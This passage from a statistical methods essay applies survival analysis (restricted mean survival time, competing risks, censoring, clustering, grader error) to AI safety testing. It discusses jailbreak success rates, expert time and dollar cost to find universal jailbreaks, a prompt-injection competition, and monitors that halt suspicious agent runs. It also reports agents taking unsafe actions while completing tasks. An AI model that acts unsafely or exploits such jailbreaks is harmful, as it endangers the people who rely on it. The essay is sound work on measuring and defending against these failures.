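H fails twice as often as G but lasts 99.5% as long, so a reader given only the second figure would reasonably conclude that they are equally safe. The ratio of their RMTLs (the average time lost to failure before the limit) does show the difference, so RMTL is better to report when failures are rare. *The use of restricted mean time lost under competing risks data* (Lyu, Hou and Chen, 2020) gives tests and a sample-size formula for RMTL itself.

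The RMST ratio also understates differences in clinical trials, though less severely. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data* compared it with the hazard ratio and found that the hazard ratio systematically showed the larger effect, whether or not the hazards were proportional. In one trial, the RMST was 4.88 months in the control group and 7.24 in the treatment group, a ratio of 0.67, while the hazard ratio was 0.48.

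Recent AI models fail rarely enough for this to matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini fails about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra but withstands 96% as many attempts.

### Relative and absolute differences

G and H differ by half an attempt, whether the tester subtracts RMSTs or RMTLs. *Bias and precision of methods for estimating the difference* describes the difference in RMST as an absolute measure, which depends on both the baseline hazard and the relative effect. If a new attack method made both hazards ten times higher, the hazard ratio would still be 2, but the difference would grow to 4.5 attempts.

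A ratio helps a developer who wants to know whether a new defence works, because the defence may well halve the hazard for other attacks too. An operator deciding whether to pay for that defence needs the absolute difference. Over 10,000 attack campaigns, G would suffer about 100 breaches and H about 200, so an operator who expects ten campaigns a year would avoid only one breach per decade by choosing G.

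Reporting RMTL makes a small difference easier to see but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to detect it. A tester would need about 3,100 runs each of G and H for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in RMTL, or about 2,350 with the log-rank test. With 200 runs of each, G would have two failures on average and H four. The 95% confidence interval for a hazard ratio based on those counts would be about 0.4 to 11.

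### No failures

There is a 13% chance that none of 200 runs of G would fail. The estimated RMST would then be exactly 100 attempts. Its standard error would be zero, because variance formulas such as the one Klinglmüller and colleagues use add up one term for each time at which a failure occurs. The confidence interval would run from 100 to 100, even though the test would not have proved that G never fails.

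A better interval comes from asking how high the failure probability could be without making this result surprising. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 200 runs fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that fewer than one in a million fails takes about 3 million.

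The same limit also bounds RMTL. A run can lose at most 99 of its 100 attempts, by failing at the first one. If at most 1.5% of runs fail, the average loss is at most 1.5 attempts, so the tester can report an RMST between 98.5 and 100. If the hazard is also constant, the average loss is at most about 0.75 attempts.

Comparisons also become unreliable. Suppose none of G's 200 runs fails and four of H's 200 do. The fitted hazard ratio of H to G is infinite. The log-rank test gives a z of about 2 and a p-value just under 0.05, but its normal approximation is poor with so few failures. If the two systems were identical, all four failures would fall in the same group 12% of the time, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.12. H would need six failures, against none for G, for the permutation p-value to fall below 0.05. If neither system fails, both have an upper limit of 1.5%, and the data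 can't show which is safer.

### Beyond the budget

Suppose an operator learns that 200 runs of 100 attempts produced no failures, and wants to know what share of runs would fail within 1,000 attempts. The answer depends on how the hazard changes after the test ends:

| Assumed hazard | Upper 95% limit on failures within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Falls steadily (Weibull shape 0.5) | 4.6% |
| Constant | 14% |
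| Rises steadily (Weibull shape 2) | 78% |

All three models are equally consistent with a test that had no failures. A tester can't use RMST to choose between them, because calculating it to 1,000 attempts requires the survival curve up to that point. A hazard ratio doesn't help either. It doesn't give the hazard of either system, and a ratio that holds within the budget may change afterwards, as the ratio of A to B does after turn 5. Feng and colleagues' power law for repeated jailbreak attempts allows extrapolation, but a tester needs some failures to estimate its exponent.

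Fewer, longer runs are often better. Twenty runs of 1,000 attempts use the same 20,000 attempts as 200 runs of 100. If none of the twenty fails, the upper limit on the probability of failure within 1,000 attempts is again 14%, but without any assumption about the hazard.

### A lower bound for one prompt

An operator may want to know how many times a system can safely answer a particular prompt. Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of generations up to the first unsafe one, designed to hold for 90% of new prompts. Their method has five steps:

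1. Generate many responses to a set of training prompts, and train a model to predict from a prompt's text the chance that a response will be unsafe.
2. Convert this chance into a provisional bound. If it is 0.1%, for example, there is a 90% chance that the first unsafe response comes at generation 106 or later, so the bound is 106.
3. Take a new set of calibration prompts and decide how many responses to generate for each before generating any. Each prompt gets either enough to check the highest bound under consideration for it or none at all, because a partial check would waste responses. Prompts that need more responses have a lower chance of selection, which keeps the expected total within the budget.
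4. Estimate how often an unsafe response comes before the bound. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to make up for similar prompts that got no responses.
5. Raise or lower the bounds together until this happens for about 10% of prompts.

For a new prompt, the tester only has to run the prediction model. The guarantee for a new prompt, with T as the generation of its first unsafe response and L as its bound, is:

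P(T ≥ L) ≥ 0.9 − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight in step 4. Because the calibration data could be unrepresentative by chance, the guarantee itself holds with probability 1 − δ. It doesn't require the prediction model to be accurate or responses to the same prompt to be independent.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentences from a public dataset for measuring toxicity. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and used an automatic classifier to judge whether its completion was toxic. The experiment used about 30 million responses. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, γ = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees that the bound holds for at least 85.6% of new prompts. The bound held for close to 90% at every budget, with little variation over five repeats. Without calibration,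 the bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler method of allocating responses that ignored the prompt's text gave bounds that failed too often when the budget was small.

The method doesn't extrapolate. In this experiment, the average budget was at most 1,200 responses per prompt, and no bound could exceed twice that average. For a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response, the ideal bound would be about 105,000 responses, but the method could report no more than 2,400.

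The 90% target is also an average over all prompts, so the bounds could meet it even if they were wrong for every prompt in the most dangerous tenth. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't hold within a group of prompts chosen for their high or low bounds, so an operator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and rely on 90% of those bounds being correct.

These bounds are a poor way to compare two systems. Llama's average bound rose with the tester's budget although the model had not changed, so a higher bound may only mean that the tester had a larger budget. It is better to run both systems on the same prompts with the same budget and report the difference in RMTL. But that difference is an average, so an operator can't use it to determine how many generations are safe for a particular prompt.

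### Ten minutes and seven hours

Some testers publish how much effort it takes to break a system, in expert hours or dollars. Either unit can be used as the time scale for measuring time to failure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The Institute looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests in that area. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier model and over 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

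Each figure is a single failure time from one test of one model. If the hazard of finding a jailbreak is constant over time, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of two such times runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 42, the interval is 1.1 to about 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, but the true factor could easily be 4 or 400. The interval would be narrower if search times varied less than a constant hazard implies, but one time per model is not enough to estimate that variation.

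The expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness and had to develop a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes for the earlier model may therefore depend heavily on what the expert already knew, and an expert who hadn't heard of the weakness might have taken hours.

A UK government press release from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Two tests can't support such a general claim, and the Institute itself reports that progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the Institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The talk also repeats the 10-minute and 7-hour figures but adds no new evidence for them.

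The Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If it published how many hours of expert work each one took, readers could draw survival curves for older and newer systems and compare their RMSTs over, say, the first eight hours.

### What the $14,000 figure means

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

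The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at average costs of $58 and $278 per jailbreak. No random or expert candidate was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that these two models had "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000".

FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 candidates on each model without success, which amounts to one censored run per model. By the 3/n bound, up to 0.3% of the wider pool of candidates could still be universal jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker would have to try 333 candidates on average. The $14,200 figure for each model is the estimated cost of testing that many, not the amount FAR.AI spent.

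Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. However, this bound applies to the average cost. If 0.3% of candidates worked, 63% of attackers would succeed before spending that much, and 10% before spending $1,500.

The estimate is also the same, $14,200, whether the attacker tests every candidate on 103 requests or first discards those that do badly on eight requests. If nearly all candidates fail this first check, the published formula implies that the check should cut the cost by a factor of about 13. So if $14,200 is right for an attacker who skips the check, the bound for one who uses it may be nearer $1,100.

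The 1,000 candidates share 23 core strategies, with about 43 candidates for each, so they are not independent trials. If a model's defences detect a strategy in all its variations, the search provides only 23 independent trials, and the upper limit on the share of working candidates rises from 0.3% to 12%. The actual amount of evidence is between these extremes. FAR.AI's formula corrects for near-duplicates, but the correction depends on the candidates that succeed, so it can't help when none do.

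Some successes may also have gone unrecorded. People who checked a sample of responses found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread evenly, since the graders recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. But the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models it covered, so nobody knows how often the graders miss jailbreaks of those models.

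FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. The estimates of $14,200 and $58 differ by a factor of 245, but much of this comes from the assumed cost of testing. About one random candidate in 16 worked on Grok, compared with at most one in 333 for Claude and GPT, so the success rates differ by a factor of at least 21. The rest comes from the cost per candidate, which is about $43 in the $14,200 estimate and under $4 for Grok.

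Counting candidates instead of dollars avoids this problem. With a limit of 1,000 random candidates, the estimated RMST is about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini. For Claude and GPT the estimate is 1,000 with a standard error of zero, but the true value would be about 317 if 0.3% of candidates work.

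## What if runs end for other reasons or are not independent?

So far, every run has either failed or still been going when the tester stopped watching. A run can also end because the AI agent finishes its task, or because it stops safely and hands over to a person. A run that ends in either of these ways can no longer fail, so these endings are competing events.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives an example in which an agent has up to ten attempts. At each attempt, it has a 0.10 chance of a safety failure and a 0.10 chance of completing its task, and either one ends the run. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 fail and 100 finish at the first attempt, which leaves 800. At the second, 80 fail and 80 finish. After ten attempts, 44.6% of runs have failed, 44.6% have finished and 10.7% are still going.

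A tester who treats the completed runs as censored would report that 65.1% fail, because the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the hazard is 0.10 at every attempt and 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.651. That is the share of runs that would fail if agents could never finish their tasks. An operator whose agents do finish would see 44.6% of runs fail.

The 44.6% is the cumulative incidence of failure:

F(K) = f(1) × R(0) + f(2) × R(1) + … + f(K) × R(K − 1)

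Here f(t) is the failure hazard at attempt t, and R(t) is the share of runs still going after attempt t. R(t) falls when a run ends for any reason, whereas the Kaplan-Meier curve falls only when a run fails. The Aalen-Johansen estimator applies this formula to real data, treating runs that reach the budget as censored.

### Time lost to each kind of ending

The area under the cumulative incidence curve is the average time lost to failure, and a run that completes its task counts as losing none. The table compares the agent above with one that has the same failure hazard but finishes tasks faster.

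| | First agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure hazard per attempt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Completion hazard per attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Runs that fail within ten attempts | 44.6% | 24.8% |
| Attempts lost to failure | 2.77 | 1.88 |
| Attempts lost, if completed runs count as censored | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The hazard ratio and the ratio of the ordinary RMSTs are both 1. But an operator with a fixed list of tasks would have far fewer failures with the faster agent, because it needs fewer attempts per task. An operator who gives each agent new work as soon as it finishes would see the same number of failures per attempt from both agents.

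An agent that gives up immediately would lose no time to failure either, so a tester should also report the time lost to other endings. Scheike and Holst do this for 408 patients who had a bone marrow transplant, with a limit of 30 years. (Months seem more likely than years, as the original study dates from 2002.) Among patients whose donor cells had not been depleted of T cells, those with low platelet counts lost 16.4 years on average, 12.1 to deaths caused by the treatment and 4.3 to relapse. Those with high counts lost 6.9 years to deaths caused by the treatment and 4.2 to relapse, so nearly all the difference came from those deaths.

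The order of events matters too. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test of agents that work with files, web pages and other tools, 97% of the 4,461 unsafe runs also completed their task. A tester who recorded only how each run ended would count most of these unsafe runs as successes.

Most published tests don't report enough for such an analysis. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that none published every field needed to estimate all the hazards. He found that 79 did not separate runs that used up their budget from runs that failed, including papers that never mention the distinction. Counting unclear cases would make it 90. When a second person coded 30 of the evaluations, the two agreed on questions like this one only about three quarters of the time, so the exact count is uncertain. In the ten-attempt example, counting runs that used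 up their budget as failures would raise the failure rate from 44.6% to 55.4%. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their agents could end a run early in only one way.

### When stopping depends on the risk of failure

Informative censoring, which is censoring related to later failure, biases both RMST and the hazard ratio, and the bias can go either way.

Testers who give up on hard targets make a system look worse. Suppose System C has a hazard of 0.2 per turn on easy scenarios and 0.01 on hard ones, in equal numbers. After five turns, testers abandon half of the hard scenarios in which C has not yet failed. The remaining runs contain too many easy scenarios, so C's estimated survival at turn 20 falls from 41% to 33%, and its RMST falls from 11.58 turns to 10.69. The lower survival estimate is about the same as the turn-20 survival of System D, which has twice C's hazard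 on every scenario.

If the tester recorded which scenarios were hard, they can easily remove this bias by drawing a separate survival curve for each difficulty and averaging the two. This works because the abandoned runs were no different from other runs on hard scenarios. Scheike and Holst's software does the equivalent with weights that allow censoring rates to differ between groups.

A monitor that stops suspicious runs usually has the opposite effect. Suppose System B has a hazard of 0.02 per turn, so without a monitor it fails in 33.2% of 20-turn runs. If a monitor catches half of B's failures just before they happen, and the tester treats the stopped runs as censored, B's hazard appears to be 0.01 and its failure rate 18.2%. Compared with B running unmonitored, B with the monitor would have a hazard ratio of 0.5 and an RMST 1.59 turns longer.

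The 18.2% isn't correct for the monitored system either. If operators will use the monitor, its stops are competing events, and 16.6% of runs fail. To learn about the model alone, the tester should let the monitor raise alarms without stopping runs. As Bouke points out, a monitor that only observes does not end runs, and the analysis has to treat it separately.

Changing a budget after seeing the responses causes a similar problem. If a tester extends only the runs that seem close to failing, the later part of the curve comes entirely from those runs and falls too fast. Davidov and colleagues therefore fix every budget before sampling starts.

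Some interruptions are outside the tester's control. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated graders, excluded commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. If a provider suspends accounts after the most worrying conversations, it removes the runs that were closest to failure.

Missing verdicts can also be informative. Of the 6,560 runs in *AgentS4D*, 128 had no clear safety verdict. Only 9% of these had completed their task, compared with 94% of all runs, so they were not a random sample. They make little difference here, because the share of unsafe runs is 68% if all 128 were safe and 70% if none were. But in a test where 1% of runs are recorded as failures, the true rate could be nearly 3% if the same proportion of verdicts were missing.

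### Systems in everyday use

People start conversations with a deployed system on different dates, and the developer may update the system while some conversations are still going. The simplest approach is to end the follow-up of every open conversation at the update and analyse the new version separately. This is harmless if the developer chose the date in advance. But if the developer hurried the update because of a wave of attacks, follow-up ends when the open conversations were at most risk, and the old version will look safer than it was.

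Users and attackers also change over time. Suppose an old model has a hazard of 0.01 per turn from January to June and 0.02 from July, when attackers discover a better method. A new model launched in July has a hazard of 0.015. If the old model has equal numbers of conversations in each half of the year, its RMST over 20 turns is 17.41 for the whole year and the new model's is 17.39, so they look equally safe. From July, when both are available, the new model's RMST is 0.77 turns longer than the old model's, and the hazard ratio is 0.75.

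Medical researchers have this problem in platform trials, where they add and drop treatments while keeping a shared control group. In *Causal Survival Analysis in Platform Trials with Non-Concurrent Controls*, D'Alessandro, Adhikari and Santacatterina (2026) recommend comparing RMST using only controls who joined while the new treatment was available, unless there is good reason to think earlier controls are comparable. Adding earlier controls can introduce bias, and with the method they prefer, it doesn't improve precision if the joining date alone determines which treatments a patient could get. An AI developer can go further by randomly assigning new conversations to the old or new model during the same weeks.

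### Runs that share a scenario or an attacker

The standard errors in earlier sections treat runs as independent. Runs with the same prompt, scenario or attacker tend to have similar outcomes, so 200 such runs contain less information than 200 unrelated ones.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. When agents were using tools, 4.82% of attempts succeeded (95% confidence interval 4.68% to 4.96%). An interval that narrow would be right for about 90,000 independent attempts. But 50 people made about 88% of all attempts, and anyone could reuse an attack that had worked elsewhere. Four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single person.

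A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent attempts by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If everyone contributes equally, m is the number of attempts per person. Otherwise, it is the sum of the squared contributions divided by the total, which is at least 4,200 in this competition. The report doesn't give ρ, but even a value of 0.01 would make the factor about 43. The 271,588 attempts would then provide about as much information as 6,300 independent ones.

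The competition data also have the problems described above, because participants chose when to give up and which model to attack next, and one model joined only for the second wave. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. They caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

In a planned test, the choice of scenarios can matter more than the number of runs. The table shows four ways to compare C and D with 200 runs of each, when the true difference in RMST over 20 turns is 2.02.

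| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 200 scenarios for C and another 200 for D, one run each | 0.81 |
| 20 scenarios for C and another 20 for D, ten runs each | 2.21 |
| The same 20 scenarios for both, ten runs each | 0.45 |
| The same 200 scenarios for both, one run each | 0.44 |

When each system is tested on its own 20 scenarios, one system may get more of the easy ones by chance. A tester who ignored this and used a standard error of 0.81 instead of 2.21 would get a "95%" confidence interval that contains the true difference only about half the time. Running each scenario a thousand times instead of ten would reduce the correct standard error only from 2.21 to 2.17.

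Pairing solves most of the problem because both systems face the same mix of scenarios. For each scenario, the tester calculates the average of min(T, τ) for each system and subtracts one from the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. It also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs, because each scenario contributes only one difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives paired and clustered formulas for ordinary test scores, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects them to methods for more than two models. C and D are close to a best case for pairing, since difficulty affects both systems in much the same way.

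If some runs break off early, or the analysis is more complicated, the tester can resample whole clusters. The tester draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each scenario drawn, and recalculates the difference in RMST. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval. The Python package *evalci* (2026) does this for ordinary test scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, because different wordings of one question are not independent. When a few attackers produce most of the data, the tester should resample attackers instead. *Random Effect Restricted Mean Survival Time Model* (Hanada and Kojima, 2024) describes an alternative, a regression that gives each cluster its own random effect.

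The right standard error also depends on what the result should apply to. NIST, the US standards institute, advises evaluators to state whether they measure performance on a fixed set of questions or on a wider population of similar ones. With 20 scenarios and ten runs of each, the standard error of C's RMST is 0.31 for those scenarios and 1.5 for all scenarios of the same kind, and an operator would normally want the second figure.

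If scenarios have different numbers of runs, the average over scenarios may differ from the average over runs. *Estimands and doubly robust estimation for cluster-randomized trials with survival outcomes* (2025) shows that the two averages measure different effects when the effect varies with cluster size (here, the number of runs per scenario). Giving every scenario the same number of runs avoids having to choose between them.

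All of this is much easier in AI testing than in medicine. A patient in a survival trial usually gets one treatment and can die only once, so doctors have to look for similar patients to form pairs. An AI tester can repeat a scenario, which is useful because the outcomes vary. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they ran it again on the same model. If the attacker learns, the tester should reset the attacker's memory between systems so that the second system doesn't face a more experienced attacker.

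### Mistakes by the grader

In a time-to-failure test, a single false alarm ends the run. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, a faultless system would get through 50 turns in 0.99^50, or 60.5%, of its runs. The other 39.5% would end in a recorded failure, and the system's RMST would be 39.5 turns instead of 50.

False alarms and missed failures affect the two measures differently. The table compares two systems with constant hazards of 0.01 and 0.02 per turn, assuming that the grader has the same error rates for both and that a run continues after a missed failure.

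| Grader | Hazard ratio | Difference in RMST over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0 | 1.59 turns |
| Flags 1% of safe turns | 1.5 | 1.40 turns |
| Misses half of all failures | 2.0 | 0.87 turns |

False alarms add about the same amount to both hazards, which pulls their ratio towards 1 but has less effect on the difference in RMST. Missing half the failures halves both hazards, so their ratio stays the same but the difference in RMST shrinks.

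Both kinds of error are common. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested a specialised classifier that found 97% of harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general language models used as graders found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four graders with human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. Another automated grader had already flagged every response in the sample, so these were difficult cases, and accuracy on ordinary responses is probably higher. But a time-to-failure test depends on such cases, because a run ends at the first flag. Attacks that generate many responses also have more chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

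The study recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. A tester could also require a second grader to confirm each flag. If both graders had a 1% false-alarm rate on each turn and made mistakes independently, only 0.5% of faultless 50-turn runs would end early. But the study also found that graders often agree and are still wrong, so it is safer to have a person check the flagged turns. If the person rejects a flag, the run should continue from that turn.

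With a small set of human labels, a tester can also correct the results statistically. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such labels to estimate a grader's detection and false-alarm rates, and then adjusts a test of whether the failure rate is too high. The same idea gives an approximate correction for the hazard at each turn, if the grader misses few failures:

true hazard = (observed hazard − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

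If the false-alarm rate is 1% and every failure is detected, an observed hazard of 0.0199 corrects to 0.01. But the correction needs many labeled turns when failures are rare. If people check 200 safe turns and find two false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.1% to 3.6%, so the corrected hazard could be from zero to 0.019.

The choice of grader adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade the same 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. In his safety and politics examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. He recommends a small pilot in which every grader scores the same responses, to show whether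 adding graders or adding scenarios would improve precision more.

### What a test should record

Bouke proposes recording each attempt in its own row so that a tester can estimate the hazard of each kind of ending. The first three rows of the table below follow that proposal, with figures from the audit of 102 evaluations. The other rows cover the remaining problems in this section.

| What to record | Why it matters | Findings of the audit |
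|---|---|---|
| The clock, the budget, and whether the agent knows the budget | An agent may act differently near a limit it knows about | 17 different clocks in use; 90 evaluations don't say whether the agent knew |
| When and how each run ended: failure, completion, safe stop, monitor, fault or full budget | Separates competing events from censoring | 58 don't record safe stops at all |
| What happened at each step, including any violation that the environment blocked | Separates the agent's behaviour from the test's safeguards | 26 released at least some step-by-step records |
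| Scenario, attacker and batch | Allows pairing and resampling by cluster | – |
| Exact system version and start date | Allows comparison over the same period | – |
| The grader's version, its verdict on every turn, and any human check | Allows correction of grading errors | – |

The tester should let runs continue past the first flagged turn where it is safe. If a person later rejects the flag, or the tester adopts a stricter definition of failure, the new failure time will already be in the record.
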